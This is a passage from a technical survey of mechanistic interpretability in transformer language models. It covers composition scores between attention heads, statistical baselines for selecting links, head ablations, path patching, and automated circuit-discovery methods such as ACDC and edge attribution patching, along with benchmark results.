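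The sums Σp_k² and Σq_l² are larger when a head concentrates its strength in fewer directions, and the same raw score is then fewer standard deviations above chance. Suppose a pair in GPT-2 small has C² = 0.0015, compared with 0.0013 by chance. If both heads spread their strength evenly over 64 directions, the pair is 7.5 standard deviations above chance. If each uses only ten directions, it is 1.1 standard deviations above, which is unremarkable.

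For two neurons, each with a single direction, C is the absolute cosine between the vector one writes and the vector the other reads. Wang found that 140,927 of the 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small have a C of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

### Seven models compared with chance

Wang scored every pair of heads in seven models and expressed each score as z, the number of standard deviations above or below chance. The table gives the percentage of pairs with z of at least 2, then the percentage with z of −2 or less.

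| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

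Pairs of trained heads rarely score at the chance level. In models with random initial weights, only 2–3% of pairs score more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. Pairs below chance are as informative as pairs above it, because they show that training has moved what one head writes away from what another reads.

In every model, at least half of the V-composition links are below chance. This fits the small contribution of virtual attention heads in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, though Wang leaves the cause open. The minority above chance can still be strong, with a median z of 15 in GPT-2 small. For the three Pythia models, the V-composition figures are also the most reliable, because the formulas for Q- and K-composition omit rotary position encoding.

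Public checkpoints of Pythia-160m show when these patterns appear. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of K-composition links and 73% of Q-composition links were already above chance, and almost none were below it. Avoidance came later, with the share of V-composition links below chance rising from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end of training. The patterns appeared in the same order in Pythia-2.8B.

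When connections in GPT-2 small are averaged over whole layers, the heads of the first layer (layer 0) mostly connect weakly to the heads of the next seven layers but strongly to those of the last two and to the unembedding. Heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to connect to heads in the next one to three layers. The learned position vectors connect strongly to the heads of layers 1 and 2 and weakly to almost all others.

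### Selecting exceptional links

Random rotation is a poor baseline for choosing which links to study because too many links exceed it. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 47% of the links in GPT-2 small score at least two standard deviations above chance. Passing this test shows only that trained weights differ from random ones. Many heads may also share a few widely used directions of the residual stream, which would raise the scores of pairs with no particular relationship.

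Wang therefore uses a second baseline, taken from the trained links themselves. Each link competes only with links of the same kind whose heads are the same number of layers apart. With three kinds of composition and eleven possible distances, GPT-2 small has 33 such groups. Within a group, the new score is

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the group's median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a group has a median of 0.06 and a spread of 0.01 on this measure. A link with a score of 0.07 is then almost twice the chance level of 0.036 but only one standard deviation above its peers.

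Medians matter here because the exceptional links would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the estimated spread rose as much as fivefold in some groups, and 61% of the selected links were no longer selected.

With thousands of links to test, some will look exceptional by luck. Wang limits this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected links that are in fact ordinary. It has three steps:

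1. Convert each z into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary link would score at least that high.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and select the first k links.

If all m links were ordinary, about 0.05k of them would have p-values below that threshold, so at most about 5% of the k selected links should be there by luck. The procedure, applied separately to each kind of composition, selected 1,051 of the 28,512 links in GPT-2 small (3.7%) and 115,793 of the 1,523,712 in Pythia-6.9B.

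The 5% limit depends on ordinary scores following a bell curve in the upper tail, where links are selected. A "false" discovery here is only a link whose score is typical of its group, and such a link may still have an important function in the model.

The grouping also affects conclusions about distance. In GPT-2 small, the procedure selected at least one link for 6.4% of head pairs one layer apart and 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart. Wang takes this as evidence of long-range communication. However, each distance has its own baseline, so the figures show that distant pairs are more likely to contain outliers, not that their links are stronger overall.

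### Testing one group of heads

The selected links join 133 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into one connected network. Wang divided it into five communities of 19 to 38 heads with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal links than their members' total link counts would predict. The procedure used no information about what any head does, yet one community of 30 contains all five of the model's best-known induction heads and two of its three main name movers. These seven heads shared a community in each of ten runs with different random seeds. The previous-token head 4.11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero) is the strongest K-composition writer into each of the five induction heads.

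To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The drop in loss from the original tokens to the copy measures how well the model copies from its context. Wang then froze sets of heads by replacing the values each head had gathered through attention with their average over many prompts. For comparison, Wang also froze random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

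| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Copying lost | Median loss for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Community without those five | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The third row is the most informative. Freezing the whole community was bound to do considerable damage because it includes the induction heads. But freezing only the other 25 heads did far more damage than freezing random heads, so the map revealed parts of the mechanism that a search for the induction pattern had missed.

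Most of these heads appear somewhat interchangeable. Freezing head 4.11 and the other 24 separately reduced copying only slightly, but freezing them together removed 72.9% of it. Presumably some of the 24 can supply information about previous tokens when head 4.11 cannot. Ablating heads one at a time would have made head 4.11 look almost irrelevant, although it writes most strongly into the induction heads. The community also has other functions, since freezing all of it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51.

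Wang repeated the experiment on five other models, with an extra control of random heads from outside the community, in any layer:

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
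| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest replication. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because random heads did nearly as much damage as the community, and Wang does not count it as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 43% of all heads, so it does little to narrow a search. So many of its heads share layers that half of each layer-matched random set had to come from the community. Wang tested only the community already known to contain induction heads, so the functions of the other communities remain unknown.

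Wang also used the scores to look for important directions in the stream. To measure how widely the model uses a direction, Wang added up its squared scores with every head's query, key, value and output matrices, and with the embedding and unembedding. From the ten most widely used directions, Wang picked the two with the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Deleting these two before every layer removed 82–96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

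The side effects on ordinary text were large, with the loss rising by 1.3 to 3.4 in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. An increase of 8 divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 3,000, so the Pythia models had lost much more than the ability to copy. The method also needed recorded activations to find positional information in the Pythia models.

### Comparing weights with activity

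If strong links carry a lot of information, the heads they connect might be active at the same time. Li and colleagues tested this with methods from neuroscience, where researchers compare the brain's physical connections with correlations in its activity. They measured the connection between two heads by summing the pair's three composition norms, and each head's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the stream at each token. They ran the models on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of varied text, removed the effect of the stream's own length, and correlated the activity of every pair of heads.

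Over all pairs of an earlier and a later head, connection and joint activity were almost uncorrelated, with correlations of −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was higher within some parts of a model, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia-160M's layers and 0.20 in the middle and last thirds of GPT-2 small's.

These results are a reason not to treat a map of weights as a map of activity, but they don't directly test the composition score. Li and colleagues did not divide the norms by the size of the two matrices, so heads with large weights count as strongly connected to everything. The length of an output also doesn't capture its direction. With Q- or K-composition, an earlier head might completely change where a later head attends without changing the length of the later head's output.

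Li and colleagues also partly recovered the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, this time by grouping heads by correlated activity without using the weights. They compared the groups with the seven roles that earlier work had assigned to 26 heads. Normalised mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 to 0.41, against about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles and 0.05 for a model with random weights.

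Their other measure, purity, is the share of heads that belong to the main group for their role. It was 0.81 to 0.85, compared with about 0.66 for shuffled roles. Purity is a weak test, because putting every head into a single group would score 1. The activity data contain information about roles, but the result does not show that the same circuit could be read from the weights.

### Finding channels one direction wide

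A composition score can be low even when two heads have an important link, if the link uses only a small part of what the earlier head writes. The formula for C² shows why. Let C_l be the score of the writer's l-th piece taken alone. Then

C² = Σ_l q_l C_l²,

so the score of the whole head is an average over its pieces, weighted by strength. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small has 64 equally strong pieces. One of them has a score of 0.4 with a later head, and the other 63 are at the chance level of 0.036. The whole head then scores only 0.06. If the important piece is weaker than the rest, the total is closer still to chance.

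In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such channels in the indirect object circuit. Earlier work had shown that a duplicate-token head detects the repeated name and signals this to inhibition heads, which keep a name mover from attending to that name, so that it copies the other one. When Merullo and colleagues scored whole heads, the pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

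Splitting the heads into singular pieces made the links much clearer. In inhibition head 8.6, one piece scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces when paired with name mover 9.9. The other three inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each, and the duplicate-token head had two. In Pythia-160m, one piece of an inhibition head also dominated its link to a name mover.

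The method found no such piece in the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. This is plausible because an induction head has to match any of thousands of tokens, which should take many directions, while a signal for which of two names to avoid needs only one direction. Whole-head scores may therefore work well for induction and poorly for narrower signals.

Merullo and colleagues checked the narrow channels by setting one singular value to zero and running the edited model. They measured how much more the name mover attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring piece of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring piece of each inhibition head lowered the average difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the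 piece with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The piece with the largest singular value is therefore not necessarily the one that matters to a particular later component.

To find out what the channel carries, Merullo and colleagues also replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction in which its dominant piece writes. Changing the multiple moved the name mover's attention between the first and second names, whichever name was correct. The signal therefore encodes a position in the sentence, independent of the name itself. Exchanging the inhibition heads' signals between prompts that differed only slightly reduced the logit difference between the two names by 97.5% and changed the answer in 35% of cases. This is much stronger evidence than a high score because it shows that the channel affects the output.

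The same method can suggest new links. Starting from one known piece of an inhibition head, Merullo and colleagues recovered a large part of the published circuit from the weights. They also found a strong, previously undescribed link from head 8.3 to name mover 9.9. In a test with 84 pairs of nouns and verbs, head 8.3 attended more to nouns that suited the verb, such as "pork" after "eating". But adding its dominant signal to the residual stream had inconsistent effects on the name mover. The score was useful for choosing a head to investigate, but experiments were still needed to establish what the head does.

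Splitting heads also makes chance findings more likely, because there are more links to test. GPT-2 small has 28,512 links between whole heads but about 1.8 million from single pieces of writers to whole readers. Merullo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by mostly comparing pieces within heads whose roles were already known. A search of the whole model would need a baseline like Wang's, fitted to single pieces. The pieces can also be arbitrary, because if two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions gives an equally valid decomposition, and a single channel may be divided between them.

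### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues respond to the same weakness by ignoring strength altogether. They compare the 64-dimensional space that one head can write to with the 64-dimensional space that another can read from. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. To find these angles, one takes the closest pair of directions, one from each space, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. If U and U′ have perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two spaces as their columns, then

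PK = Σ_i cos²θ_i = ‖UᵀU′‖².

For heads in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel ranges from 0 to 64 and averages 64²/768 ≈ 5.3 for random spaces. In the earlier three-coordinate example, both readers share one axis with the writer, so both have a projection kernel of 1, although their composition scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank links similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among links in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19. The choice of measure therefore matters most for the links that a screen would select.

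Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two measures by ranking all pairs of heads with each one and checking how early the 36 heads with known roles, out of 144, appeared. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have known roles. The projection kernel averaged 0.395, while the composition score averaged 0.265, barely better than chance. The projection kernel also averaged higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 to 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 to 0.190).

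This test gives a pair credit for containing heads with known roles, whether or not the two heads interact. It also favours the roles researchers happened to study. For V-composition in GPT-2 small, two standard measures of matrix similarity both outperform the projection kernel. The main comparison did not fold layer normalisation into the weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that preprocessing the weights changes composition scores substantially, so this omission may explain part of the difference.

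The projection kernel led to one unexpected finding, about head 4.7 of GPT-2 small. This head had a large overlap with many earlier and later heads, and a closer look showed that it attends mainly to its own position. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that it relays information that other heads have written, though the residual stream can carry the same information without it.

The projection kernel still misses some known links. For example, what duplicate-token heads write overlaps only slightly with what inhibition heads read for their keys, and the link does not appear even among the top 30. The kernel gives every direction equal weight, which prevents strong directions from dominating but doesn't isolate a narrow channel, since a channel one direction wide can add at most 1 to the score.

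### Effects that pairwise scores miss

Two successive links can each score highly even when no information can travel along both. Suppose head A writes to direction 1 of the stream. Head B moves the contents of direction 1 to direction 2, and the contents of direction 3 to direction 4. Head C reads only direction 4. The links from A to B and from B to C are both strong, but nothing that A writes can reach C through B, because B moves it to direction 2. The product of all three matrices is therefore zero. Detecting this requires computing that product, and GPT-2 small has 380,160 combinations of three heads.

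Screening pairs of heads also misses effects that pass through MLP layers. Wang's map includes links between heads and neurons, and one experiment tested these by freezing the neurons with the strongest links into the five induction heads of GPT-2 small. The top 100 neurons accounted for less than 1% of copying. The top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, accounted for 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. The neurons with high scores did matter, but their effect was spread over hundreds of them. The links into and out of a neuron also do not give the strength of the whole route, because the neuron's response is nonlinear.

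Finally, the composition score treats all inputs to the writer as equally likely. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the Frobenius norm gives the typical size of a matrix's output when its inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Real stream vectors heavily favour some directions. A strong link between two heads can therefore run through a direction that almost never carries a signal, while a weaker link is active on every sentence. Finding which links carry a signal on a given text requires running the model.

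## Choosing paths by running the model

Running a model with part of its computation removed shows whether that part affects the output. Researchers have removed anything from every path of a given order to a single edge, the direct link from one component to another.

### Removing a whole order of paths

A virtual attention head has no activation of its own that a researcher could set to zero, because it exists only as a term in the expanded sum. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove such terms from an attention-only model without writing out the sum:

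1. Run the model on a text and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with these patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Every head now reads only the embeddings, and the logits contain only the direct path.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now contain the direct path and all paths through one head.
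4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition adds the paths of the next order.

In the earlier three-token example, the full result at position 3 was c + 2b + 3b + 6a. The second run gives only c. The saved outputs from that run are 2a at position 2 and 2b at position 3 for the layer-1 head, and 3b at position 3 for the layer-2 head. The third run adds these and gives c + 2b + 3b. The layer-2 head's input at position 2 is now b + 2a, so its saved output at position 3 is 3b + 6a, and the fourth run gives the full result.

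The difference in loss between two successive runs is the marginal effect of one order. A model with L layers needs L + 2 runs to cover all orders. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2.3 × 10¹³ paths but needs only 14 runs.

Elhage and colleagues found that second-order terms had only a small marginal effect in their two-layer model. They had already seen no significant V-composition between individual heads, but many weak virtual heads could still have mattered together. They concluded that the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer, deserve attention first.

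This result does not carry over to deep models, which have far more pairs of heads and also longer paths. The test also does not measure Q- and K-composition, as Elhage and colleagues stress. They note that variants of the algorithm could isolate either one. The frozen patterns already contain the effects of both, so an induction head counts as a first-order term even though it would attend elsewhere without the previous-token head. Because the test gives only one number for each order, the effects of a useful virtual head and a harmful one could cancel. A virtual head that matters only in rare texts would hardly change the average loss.

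### Testing a chosen set of paths

Path patching tests whether a set of paths is enough to produce a behaviour. The researchers who found the indirect object circuit used a simple form of it, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* extends it to any set of paths. The method uses the treeified graph described earlier, in which every path has its own copy of the input. The chosen paths receive a reference text, and all other paths receive a second, counterfactual text. If the other paths are unimportant, the output should match that of an ordinary run on the reference text.

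One experiment tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. An induction head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and each can come from the embedding or from any of the eight first-layer heads, which makes 27 paths. The standard account needs only three of them: queries and values directly from the embedding, and keys from the previous-token head. The score measured how much of the induction heads' effect on the loss the chosen paths preserved. A score of 0% meant that the hypothesis did no better than ignoring the induction heads.

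| Paths kept | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Adding information about the same tokens relayed by other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Adding information from the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| Adding the source token's own identity to the keys of one head | 73.5% |

The last refinement came from looking at the tokens on which the patched model did worst. One of the induction heads also attended to tokens that tend to recur in any text, whatever came before them. The finding that several recent tokens matter agrees with the corrected composition scores of Elhage and colleagues, whose induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two studies used different models and methods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the standard account is too simple.

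The counterfactual text determines what the test measures. After prompts such as "The organization estimates that 30-", GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced this to 82.5%, but substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that a number is present, not which number it is, so a test of how the model uses the number's size can leave this head out. Methods can disagree much more than this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other texts led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

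In path patching, someone has to propose the paths. As a simple automatic alternative, the researchers tested each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 100 pairs of number prompts, which takes 14,400 patched runs. They then added heads in order of their effect. Keeping the paths through eight heads, along with all the MLP layers, recovered 98.0% of the behaviour.

### Searching backwards from the output

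In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which works on a graph of components and edges. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Of these, 28,512 are the Q-, K- and V-composition links between heads counted earlier, and most of the others involve the embedding, the MLP layers or the output.

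The user supplies prompts that show the behaviour, corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save what every component writes.
2. Start at the output with all edges in place.
3. Take one incoming edge and replace the signal on it with the corrupted version. Measure how far the predictions now differ from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions.
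4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. When all incoming edges have been tested, move to the next component back and repeat until the embedding is reached.

Testing each edge takes one run over the batch of prompts, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 9.5 × 10¹⁶ routes through heads and MLP layers but needs fewer than 33,000 tests, because a route is kept only if all its edges are, and a single test can therefore eliminate every route that uses an edge. If a component loses all its outgoing edges, its inputs can no longer affect the output, so its incoming edges also fail the test.

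Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on three tasks that people had already analysed by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the docstring task, a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The third task is indirect object identification.

| Task | Threshold τ | Edges kept | Edges considered |
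|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.01585 | 68 | about 32,000 |
| Indirect object | 0.00398 | 443 | 32,923 |
| Docstring | 0.005 | 258 | 1,377 |
| Docstring | 0.095 | 34 | 1,377 |

The Greater-Than run used a difference in probability instead of the KL divergence. Earlier manual work had already found all 68 Greater-Than edges. A stricter run on the indirect object task returned nine heads, all from the known circuit of 26. That run treated each head's three inputs as one and took eight minutes on a data-centre graphics card. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

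ACDC selects edges, which narrows down the paths without testing each one. If it keeps the edges for A → B → C and D → B → E, it also keeps the paths A → B → E and D → B → C, whether or not information travels along them.

### What a backward search can miss

Conmy and colleagues built a small model in which two heads each write 1 to the residual stream, and an MLP outputs 1 if at least one head does. Removing the first head's edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC drops it. Removing the second head's edge would then change the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but includes only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

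The effects of many weak edges can also add up. With a threshold of 0.004, the search could remove 500 edges that each raise the divergence by 0.003, for a total of 1.5. For comparison, the hand-built indirect object circuit differs from the full model by 0.44.

Backup heads cause similar omissions. In GPT-2 small, they take over when name movers are missing, so a search could remove a name mover's edges and keep its backup's, even though the backup is mostly inactive in the intact model.

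The algorithm also tends to miss parts that work against a behaviour, such as the copy-suppressing heads. ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold when it used the difference between the two names' logits as its measure. When it used the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that were not in the published circuit.

### Scoring every edge with one gradient

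Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once. Let e be the signal along an edge and L the measure of performance. Replacing the clean signal with the corrupted one changes L by approximately

(e_corrupt − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e,

with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. One forward pass on each prompt gives the two signals. A single backward pass gives all the derivatives, because every edge into the same input of a component shares one derivative. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, keeps the k edges with the largest estimates in absolute value, so the user chooses the size of the circuit directly.

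The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes in ACDC grows exponentially with the number of components. This appears to be a mistake, since ACDC tests each edge only once.

EAP matched the hand-built circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, although its estimates were poor. On the docstring task, the squared correlation between estimated and measured effects was only 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects. A rough ranking was apparently enough to separate most circuit edges from the rest. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the result further, so careful testing is still useful after a fast first pass.

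The estimate fails where the response is flat. Suppose L rises one-for-one with a signal up to 1 and then stays constant, and the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers L by 1, but the derivative at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the derivative at several points between the two values. Here the average is 0.5, which multiplied by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of −1. EAP-IG needs more passes than EAP, and 30 steps is a typical choice.

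### How an edge relates to a virtual weight

The EAP score contains a virtual weight. Let the writer's activations change by Δa between the two prompts, so that its output changes by W_O Δa. Let γ be the derivative of L with respect to what the reader computes from the stream with its input matrix W_I. If the normalisation scale stays fixed, the score of the edge is

γᵀ (W_I W_O) Δa.

The matrix in the middle is the virtual weight matrix. If the reader is a head, W_I is W_Q, W_K or W_V. The other two factors, Δa and γ, come from running the model. Δa shows whether the writer's activations differ between the two prompts. If the writer is a head, Δa is the change in its averaged values. γ shows whether the rest of the model responds to the reader.

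Suppose two neurons are joined by a virtual weight of 2. If the first neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 between the two prompts, and L changes by 0.5 per unit of the second neuron's input, the score is 0.5 × 2 × (−2) = −2. If the first neuron is equally active on both prompts, or nothing later uses the second neuron's output, the score is zero even though the virtual weight is still 2. We can therefore use the product of weights to explain how an edge can carry a signal, and the intervention to test whether that signal matters on these prompts.

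If an edge's virtual weight matrix is all zeros, the edge has no effect, whatever the text, except through the normalisation scale. Intervening on an edge and seeing no change rules out an effect only for the prompts tested, and possibly not even for those, since a backup component may have compensated.

Separate scores for each edge also leave out interactions. Tan and colleagues consider two edges that enter the same component and change its input by Δm₁ and Δm₂. For small changes, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by about

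Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to that input. The MLP that needs only one of its two heads is an extreme case with large changes, since each removal has no effect alone but the two together reduce the output by 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching.

Tan and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, using models whose circuits they already knew. They measured the probability that the network ranks a true circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit. The median was 0.946 across 16 models and tasks not used in its training. It fell to 0.926 when the network could not pass information between related edges, so this information helped a little. The test models were partly artificial, and a network trained on known circuits may do worse on ordinary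 language models.

### Newer methods and benchmark results

Edge attribution is still in common use. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default. The main alternative is to learn a mask. Edge Pruning (2024) gives every edge an adjustable switch and trains all the switches together to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. This joint training can in principle keep a group of edges that each look unimportant when tested alone.

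Until recently, most papers compared methods on their own tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a shared benchmark with four tasks and hidden test data. For a circuit C, a full model N and a model ∅ with every component replaced, they define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the preference for the correct answer over the answer to a counterfactual prompt. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the edges, and derive two scores. CMD is the average distance of f from 1, so zero is best. CPR is the average of f itself, and higher counts as better. Attribution and mask learning performed best in their comparison.

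*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on this benchmark. The table shows selected scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and in Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
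| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Edges with stable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Randomly chosen edges had a CMD of 0.75 in GPT-2 small, so every method found a lot of structure there. The remaining differences of 0.01 are too small to rank the methods. Mondorf and colleagues, who submitted the combination, write in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) that the combination achieved the lowest CMD, but the organisers' table does not support this for every model and task.

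A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the correct answer on average 2.43 times as strongly as the full model did, because they leave out components that work against that answer. CPR may be useful for finding helpful components, but it is a poor measure of how well a circuit explains the model, and CMD is better for that purpose.

The method in the fourth row repeatedly resamples the training prompts and discards edges whose effect keeps changing sign. It did well in most tests but poorly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

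The method in the last row, Isolating Path Effects, is the closest to the original idea of choosing paths. It changes the signals along one complete path from embedding to logits without affecting other paths that share its edges. It did as well as any other method in GPT-2 small, but not much better than random edges in Qwen-2.5 or on arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. Scoring whole paths gives a finer description, but nobody has yet shown that it works reliably in larger models.

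Choosing the highest-scoring edges can also leave a circuit disconnected. An edge from a component that receives no clean signal carries nothing useful, however high its score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares selecting the highest-scoring edges with a procedure that keeps the circuit connected. On the indirect object task, keeping the circuit connected raised the area under EAP-IG's faithfulness curve by 0.81. Some of the apparent difference between scoring methods may therefore come from how researchers assemble the circuit.

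### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such circuits by training one edge mask and then training others with a penalty for reusing its edges. They tested each circuit by setting the signal on all edges outside it to zero. In GPT-2 small, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges both chose the correct name in every indirect object prompt, although they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Results on eight other tasks and subtasks were similar, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

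The standard methods are unstable too. Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visits the heads of a layer, which doesn't affect the model's computation. At one threshold, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 were common to all runs. With EAP, changing just the names in the prompts produced different circuits, and larger circuits overlapped less.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's result is roughly the sum of those amounts. GPT-2 small has more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ possible sets of 1,000 edges, so many different sets must have nearly the same sum. The sums can differ slightly when a task only requires the correct name to score higher than the other. Chen and colleagues prove that, under such assumptions, there are several faithful circuits with little overlap.

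How much the circuits differ depends on how closely they have to match the model. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning only to give the correct name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they trained it to reproduce the model's full distribution over next tokens, this rose to 34%, which is still far from a unique circuit. Many of the alternatives thus agree on the answer but not on the rest of the prediction.

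The circuits also share more structure than their small overlaps suggest. Twenty circuits of about 930 edges each had 11 edges in common, a tiny fraction of their union, but twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. The 11 edges alone reached more than 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%. Those three lead from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

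Head 10.7 is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues analysed, and the three edges correspond to the table they computed for it, W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E). This suggests that the small circuit works by lowering the logit of every token in the prompt. The head receives nothing through its queries and keys, so it must attend equally to every position. The repeated name occurs twice, so its logit falls about twice as far as the correct name's, which leaves the correct name ahead. In the full model, name movers copy the correct name directly. If this reading of the small circuit is right, a circuit can do a task in isolation by a method that contributes little when the whole model runs.

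The same three edges show why single-edge tests are risky. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A method that scores each edge separately in the intact model could easily discard all three.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. When they banned all three edges, their search found no accurate circuit for the whole task. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each half that did not include the core. Which edges are essential therefore depends on how broadly a researcher defines the task.

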